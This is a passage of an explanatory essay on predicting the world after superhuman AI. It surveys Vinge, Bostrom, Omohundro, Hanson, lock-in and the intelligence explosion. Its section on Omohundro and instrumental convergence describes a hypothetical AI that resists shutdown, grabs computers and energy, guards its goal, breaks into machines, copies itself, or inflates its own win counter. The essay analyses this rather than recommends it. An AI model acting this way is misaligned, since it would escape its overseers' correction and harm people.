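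The table also shows that the result becomes easier to predict as the gap grows. Vinge's second premise suggests that the further a mind is above us, the less we can say about what it will do. This is also true, but it applies to the mind's methods rather than the results. Like Yudkowsky, Vinge had himself predicted results without mentioning methods. In his 1998 reply, he recalled suggesting that after the singularity, any goal that people could state and objectively measure might be attainable. He accepted Nielsen's point that some goals would remain out of reach, such as sending signals faster than light, if physicists are right that this is impossible.

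The method works in chess because everyone knows what the players want. Suppose the grandmaster is playing his young daughter, and you think there is a 10% chance that he is trying to lose. His expected score falls from 0.999 to about 0.9. Replacing him with a perfect player wouldn't raise it, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is about his goal rather than his skill. Clemmensen objected to Hanson on similar grounds. Someone who knows a superintelligence will get what it wants, but has no idea what it wants, can predict very little. Bostrom replied in effect that its makers could choose its goals, so one might predict the outcome from the makers' values if they made no serious mistake.

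Knowing an agent's goal lets us predict only part of the outcome. We can predict that White will win a chess game without knowing which of White's pawns will still be on the board. Similarly, if a superintelligence's goal has nothing to do with people, we may know that it will succeed and still not know what will happen to us.

The method also fails when several strong agents want incompatible things. If three equally good grandmasters and our club player enter a tournament, we can be confident that the club player won't win, but each grandmaster has only about a one in three chance. Outside chess, the competitors may also make a deal, or destroy what they are competing for. Vinge imagined two states racing to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They spy on each other and take ever bigger risks in the final hours, and the result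 might be human extinction. In that case, an observer who knew both sides' goals and predicted that one of them would succeed would be wrong.

### Four things one might fail to predict

People who call the future unforeseeable may mean the timing of the change, the particular events that follow, the broad outcome, or what life would be like. Vinge's argument applies more to some of these than to others.

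| What one might fail to predict | In a chess game | Does Vinge's argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the game starts and how long it lasts | Not to the arrival of superhuman minds, but perhaps to the pace of change afterwards |
| Particular events | The moves | Yes |
| Broad outcome | Who wins | Only if the goals are unknown or strong agents compete |
| What life would be like | How the board looks to a grandmaster | Yes, especially for people whose minds have changed |

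Forecasters have done badly at predicting when superhuman minds will arrive, but the difficulty of predicting minds greater than our own doesn't explain their errors. The arrival date depends mostly on what human researchers, investors and governments do, and their minds are no greater than the forecaster's. This becomes less true as machines take over more of the research. The difficulty applies more directly to the speed of change after superhuman minds arrive, because that would depend on the machines themselves.

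Vinge's case is strongest for particular events, but it also matters least there, because people have never been able to predict such events far ahead and can often plan without doing so. For example, a town on a flood plain can decide whether to build a dam without knowing the date of the next flood.

The broad outcome is hard to foresee mainly because it depends on which goals the greater minds will have and whether one of those minds will prevail. These questions may be very hard, but they are about what people build and how the machines compete, and people can study them without superhuman intelligence.

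Someone might answer those questions correctly and still not know what life would be like. Bostrom gave the example of a future whose rulers want as much pleasure in the universe as possible. We could know this aim but be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would achieve it, or to imagine how such extreme bliss would feel. He allowed that in this sense, greater minds might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Similarly, a couple expecting their first child may know the due date, the cost of childcare and roughly how little they will sleep, and still have a poor idea of what it is like to be a parent.

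Much of what Vinge found strange about strong superhumanity is what it would be like to be a mind that can split in two, merge with another or shrink for an afternoon's work. That is hard to imagine, and no forecast of economic growth would help. In an essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention, which he attached to his reply to the critics, Vinge called the post-human era "in a sense" beyond human knowing, but he spent the next paragraph describing it and argued that it need not be a cruel world.

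## What has been predicted about that world, and on what basis?

Several writers have predicted what will happen after superhuman minds arrive, some in great detail, although Vinge argued that people can't see past that point. These writers base their predictions on things they expect to stay the same, such as the speed of light or the tendency of wages to fall when workers are plentiful.

### Expansion into space

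In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Bostrom predicted fairly confidently that a superintelligence would colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) explains how. A civilisation builds a *von Neumann probe*, a machine that can copy itself from whatever materials it finds, and sends it to another planet. The copies leave for nearby stars and copy themselves again, so the civilisation needs to launch only one probe. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes would cross our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in about a million years.

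Physics shows only that expansion to other stars is possible, so Bostrom also had to explain why a civilisation would attempt it. He argued that more matter and energy would give a civilisation more of whatever it values, and that one that stays at home risks being overrun by one that expands. He rejected the popular argument that the sun's eventual death is the motive, because that is a reason to move to another star rather than to occupy all of them.

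The main evidence against his prediction is that nobody seems to have done this. Bostrom cited an estimate of 10¹⁰ habitable planets in our galaxy. If even a few had produced such civilisations long ago, their probes should have arrived by now. He thought the most likely explanation was that intelligent life is extremely rare. Others have suggested that civilisations hide from us, or that they don't launch probes for fear that copying errors would turn the probes against them. Bostrom replied that such an explanation must hold for every civilisation among billions, and for every faction within each.

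But Bostrom allowed that if superintelligences always end up making the decisions, and there is a good reason not to expand, they might all discover it. We would expect an empty sky if intelligent life is rare, but also if every superintelligence chooses not to expand, in which case his prediction is wrong.

The laws of physics support safer but less interesting predictions. For example, nothing that leaves Earth today will be more than a thousand light years away in a thousand years, however intelligent its builder. Bostrom (2009) goes further in *The Future of Humanity*. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that if research never effectively stops, our descendants or successors will eventually gain every important ability that any possible technology could provide. We could then foresee some of these abilities by working out which machines the laws of physics allow. The conjecture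 fails if some possible machine is too hard for anyone ever to develop, and it doesn't predict when anyone will gain an ability or whether they will use it.

### What almost any goal requires

Dan Clemmensen complained in 1998 that nobody knew what would motivate a superintelligence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought one could predict some of its behaviour anyway. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, describes a powerful robot that wants only to play chess. It will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It will try to get more computers and energy to help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts. It will also protect the goal itself, because a later version that preferred some other game would play less chess. Omohundro expected it to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing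 chess", breaking into other machines and copying itself.

He assumed that powerful machines would come to act as if they had a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Machines that don't act this way can waste their resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere he likes better. A machine that can rewrite itself has a reason to look for all such weaknesses, including those its competitors haven't found and so can't exploit.

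Omohundro admitted a few exceptions. A machine in a conflict might add revenge to its goals and show this to its opponent as a deterrent. If the chess robot's goal is to raise the number in the register that counts its wins, it can change the number without ever playing.

Bostrom later named the general idea *instrumental convergence*. A simple example shows why it is plausible. Suppose a machine has one possible outcome if it is switched off and can choose among nine others if it stays on. If its goals rank the ten outcomes at random, being switched off comes first 10% of the time, so staying on is the better choice for the other 90% of possible goals.

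The machine's advantage comes entirely from having more options. If it had to choose between one outcome in which it stays on and one in which it is switched off, random goals would favour each half the time. Engineers also don't choose goals at random, and may try to build a machine that accepts being switched off. The argument is weakest for modest goals. A robot whose goal is to win one game this afternoon, and which is almost certain to win, gains very little by seizing a power station and risks being caught.

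According to an explainer from IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, these shared sub-goals make superintelligent machines only "slightly more predictable". That seems about right, since someone who knows that armies need fuel can predict that a general will guard his fuel depots, but not which country he will invade.

### A small number of end states

With his *track hypothesis*, Bostrom tried to predict the ends as well as the means. He illustrated it with a deliberately silly story in a mailing-list post, *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom, 1997). In the story, every civilisation like ours inevitably produces one of two religions, A or B, with roughly equal probability. Its followers use drugs and electrodes to keep believers and win new ones. They take over the Earth, then fill space with giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions in praise of their god. Someone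 who knew all this in advance couldn't say which religion would win or when, but could be sure that one of two kinds of centrifuge would fill the universe.

Bostrom argued that technology gives people more power to make the world fit their desires, and also to change those desires into ones they would rather have. Many lesser desires would then disappear. He thought people who play golf for fun would give it up if they could have much more fun by harmlessly stimulating their brains. If influential people have only a few ultimate values, the world could settle into only a few states. His suggestions included the greatest total pleasure, maximal reproduction, an average of what people today would like to want, and extinction.

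In 1998 he applied this to superintelligence, which he expected to keep its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. One would therefore predict the end state by finding out what the most influential people will ultimately value when someone builds the first superintelligence.

But people's values may not reduce to a few ultimate ones. A golfer may want to play golf rather than feel as if he had, and most people care about many things without having decided how to trade them off. If every mixture of values leads to a different end state, the hypothesis has too many tracks to be of much use. The condition about serious mistakes matters even more. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered catastrophe a plausible default outcome, partly because people may fail to give a machine the goals they intend. If they fail, knowing their values won't help much in predicting the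 result.

### The economics of copied minds

The most detailed account of a world after human-level machines is Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Hanson assumes that people will learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy of it on a computer before they can build human-level AI in any other way. He calls such a copy an *em*, short for "emulation". Because ems are copies of human minds, he can apply what economists and psychologists know about people to them.

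Hanson's prediction about wages follows from how easy ems would be to copy. Bostrom pointed out in 2009 that making a copy might take minutes or hours, and that the copy would have all the original's skills from the start. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and earns $20 an hour as a lawyer, anyone who makes another copy gains $19 an hour. People would therefore keep making copies until competition for work pushed the wage down to just above $1. Employers could copy an outstanding lawyer as cheaply as an average one, so Hanson expects most ems to be copies of perhaps a thousand people or fewer. Ems would also spend most of their waking hours working, because those that wanted more leisure would lose their jobs to those that didn't.

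Hanson's prediction about cities follows from the speed of light. He expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human. If people begin to notice a delay in conversation at about a tenth of a second, such an em would notice one of a ten-thousandth of a second. In that time light travels

300,000 km per second × 0.0001 seconds = 30 km

Signals have to make a round trip, so ems who want to talk without a noticeable delay must be within 15 km of each other. Hanson therefore expects them to crowd into a few extremely dense cities. He thinks the economy might double every month or so, in line with his growth modes, and that the era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it.

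The main criticism of Hanson's forecast is that its starting assumption looks wrong. By late 2026 nobody was close to emulating a human brain, while companies had trained language models to do a good deal of intellectual work without copying any brain. His argument about wages still partly holds, because language models can also be copied. Competition should push the price of their work towards the cost of running them, which would put pressure on the pay of people who do the same work. But Hanson's many predictions about how brain emulations would live, love and worship depend on their having human minds.

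Other critics accept the assumption but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thought that people would copy the most docile workers and treat them as slaves. Governments could also keep wages up by restricting copying. Hanson expects places that allow copying to outgrow those that don't, but this prediction is about politics, so it is much less certain than one based on a physical limit such as the speed of light.

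### What the classical economists foresaw

Hanson's argument about wages is a new version of one Thomas Malthus made in 1798. Malthus thought that when workers earned more than they needed to live, they would raise more children, who would eventually push wages back down. He, Adam Smith and David Ricardo wrote as the Industrial Revolution was beginning in Britain, and they too derived predictions from a few assumptions. Their record is a rough test of how well this method works when the world is about to change.

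Malthus calculated that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best grow by the same fixed amount in that time. If both started at 1 in 1798, population would have reached 512 by 2023, after nine doublings, and food would have reached 10. Malthus didn't expect population to grow 512-fold, because he thought hunger, disease and late marriage would keep it in line with the food supply. World population grew about eightfold over that period, and food production grew even more. He was more wrong about families, who in the long run had fewer children as they got richer.

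Ricardo argued in 1817 that a growing population would force farmers to use worse and worse land. Food would become more expensive, landlords would collect higher rents, and profits would fall until growth stopped. He saw, though, that Britain could postpone this by importing grain. In 1821 he changed his mind about machinery and conceded that it could harm workers. This was perceptive, since British wages lagged well behind output per worker for several decades.

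Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) describes how ten men who divided the work of making pins could produce 48,000 a day, while one man working alone might not make twenty. Smith saw that specialisation would raise output in larger markets, and worried that repetitive work would dull people's minds. He suggested that in little more than a century America might yield more tax than Britain. But he thought that a country would become as rich as its land and situation allowed, and then stop growing.

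| Prediction | What happened | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| Smith: specialisation raises output, up to a limit | British output per person has grown more than tenfold | Scale |
| Smith: companies run by managers for shareholders suit only a few routine businesses, such as banks and canals | They came to dominate most large industries | Detail, though an important one |
| Smith: America might overtake Britain in little more than a century | The American economy became larger in about the 1870s | Roughly right |
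| Malthus: higher wages lead to more children | Richer families eventually had fewer | Kind |
| Ricardo: scarce land ends growth | Farming now makes up less than 1% of British output | Kind |

The historian E. A. Wrigley explained why all three men expected growth to stop. In the economy they knew, food, cloth and most fuel came from plants and animals, so a shortage of land limited the supply of nearly everything. Coal removed this limit. The three had the relevant facts, since Smith was a friend of James Watt, who improved the steam engine, and British miners were already digging millions of tons of coal a year. All three economists reasoned well from assumptions that described most of earlier history accurately, but they didn't see which of those assumptions were about to stop being true.

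Hanson's prediction about wages avoids Malthus's mistake about families, because employers who copy workers for profit don't behave like parents. It could still fail because of another assumption that seems too obvious to mention. But three economists are a small sample, and not a random one, since Malthus is famous partly because he was wrong.

### A world that stops changing

Bostrom points out that predictions about the more distant future aren't always less reliable. For example, it may be hard to guess where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to predict that she will have reached her destination after five hours.

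In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that human-level AI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would be a form of *lock-in*, a state in which some feature of civilisation, such as its rulers or values, becomes fixed for a very long time. Past regimes fell because rulers died, their successors wanted something else, officials disobeyed or rivals invaded. AI officials needn't die, and could check each other for disloyalty. If people disagreed about what a rule meant, they could ask a stored copy of a mind that understood it. If the major powers set up the institution together, it might have no rival strong enough to overthrow it.

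The easiest part is storing the rules. Suppose that any given bit of a digital rule book has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted each year, and that machines keep 15 copies, compare them annually and restore whichever version most of them have. An error survives only if at least eight copies have it in the same year. There are 6,435 ways to choose eight copies out of fifteen, so the chance is about

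6,435 × (1/1,000)⁸ ≈ 6 × 10⁻²¹

A rule book of a billion bits would then have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of any lasting error in a million years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so a fault in the program that compares them could still corrupt them all.

Making the institution itself last is much harder. To have even odds of surviving a million years, it must have an annual risk of failure of about 0.693/1,000,000, or one in 1.4 million. At an annual risk of one in a thousand, which would be excellent for a government, it has even odds of surviving for only about 700 years. Its founders would therefore have to eliminate almost every cause of failure, including those that nobody has thought of.

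Readers can also come to interpret a perfectly preserved text differently, as religious scholars who share a scripture know. Consulting a stored mind helps only if its opinions never change. One could reset it regularly or forbid it to think about certain questions, but this might leave it unable to cope with new problems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claimed that lock-in would be feasible, which is easier to defend than the claim that it will happen.

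Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that people in power could become harder to displace. It reasons that new technology would stop disrupting them once people had invented everything important, better forecasting would help them avoid losing power by mistake, and settled star systems might be so easy to defend that nobody could conquer them. The last point is especially speculative, since nobody knows how a war between star systems would go.

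Some philosophers think human extinction is the only event whose effects on the far future we can predict. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill disagrees, and also thinks extinction might matter less than it seems to. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he considers it more likely than not that another species would develop high intelligence and advanced technology in the hundreds of millions of years that remain. If the chance of this is 60%, cutting the risk of such an extinction by one percentage point makes a long-run civilisation on Earth only 0.4 points more likely. The 60% is little more than a guess, because only one species has developed advanced technology so far.

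### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse focus more on the transition itself. They note that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the computing power needed to run an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the hardware available to run such models grows 2.5-fold. If these trends continue until AI does as much research as people do, the number of AI researchers would then grow about 25-fold a year. They think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

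To show what that would be like, they compress the century after 1925 into a decade. In that decade, about 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Equivalently, technology advances at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They predict the kinds of decision people would have to make in a hurry, for example about new weapons, the rights of digital minds and who owns resources in space, but they don't try to predict most of the inventions. They argue that people can't leave all of these decisions to superintelligent advisers, because some will come up before such advisers exist. An agreement to share power, for instance, may be possible only if people negotiate it in advance.

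The weak point is the step from research effort to progress. A century of progress can fit into a decade only if the steps that AI can't speed up, done one after another, take no more than ten years in total. A clinical trial that follows patients for fifteen years would by itself be too long. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slow or expensive experiments would hold back fields such as drug development, while mathematics and computer science advanced quickly. Research problems may also get harder. Hanson pointed out in 1998 that computer chips hadn't improved any faster, even though IQ scores had risen for decades and engineers had much better software, because chips had become harder to design.

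### Knowing which way to push

Even someone who could predict the possible end states might not know how to bring about the better ones. In her 2016 paper "Cluelessness", the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined the worry that we can't know the long-run effects of anything we do. Helping an old lady across the road may delay a driver by a few seconds, which changes when he gets home and perhaps which child he later conceives. That child's descendants will affect the world in ways nobody can calculate, for as long as there are people.

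Greaves doesn't think such cases are a serious problem. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but refusing is just as likely to, so these possibilities cancel out. She calls this *simple cluelessness*. She is more troubled by *complex cluelessness*, in which we have good reasons to expect lasting effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. A charity that saves children from malaria, for example, also changes the size of the population, which could make later generations better or worse off.

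Many decisions about AI seem to be of the complex kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share the world's data centres, so that no single ruler can seize permanent control. But sharing them might also leave more competitors racing each other and make it harder for them to agree to slow down. We can't assume that these effects cancel out, as we can with the old lady. The possibility of lock-in makes the problem worse, because without lock-in a bad policy might stop mattering within a few centuries.

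A government in this position could fund more research before it acts. But the research might also help someone who wants to lock in their own values, so the government may be clueless about the long-run effects of funding the research too.
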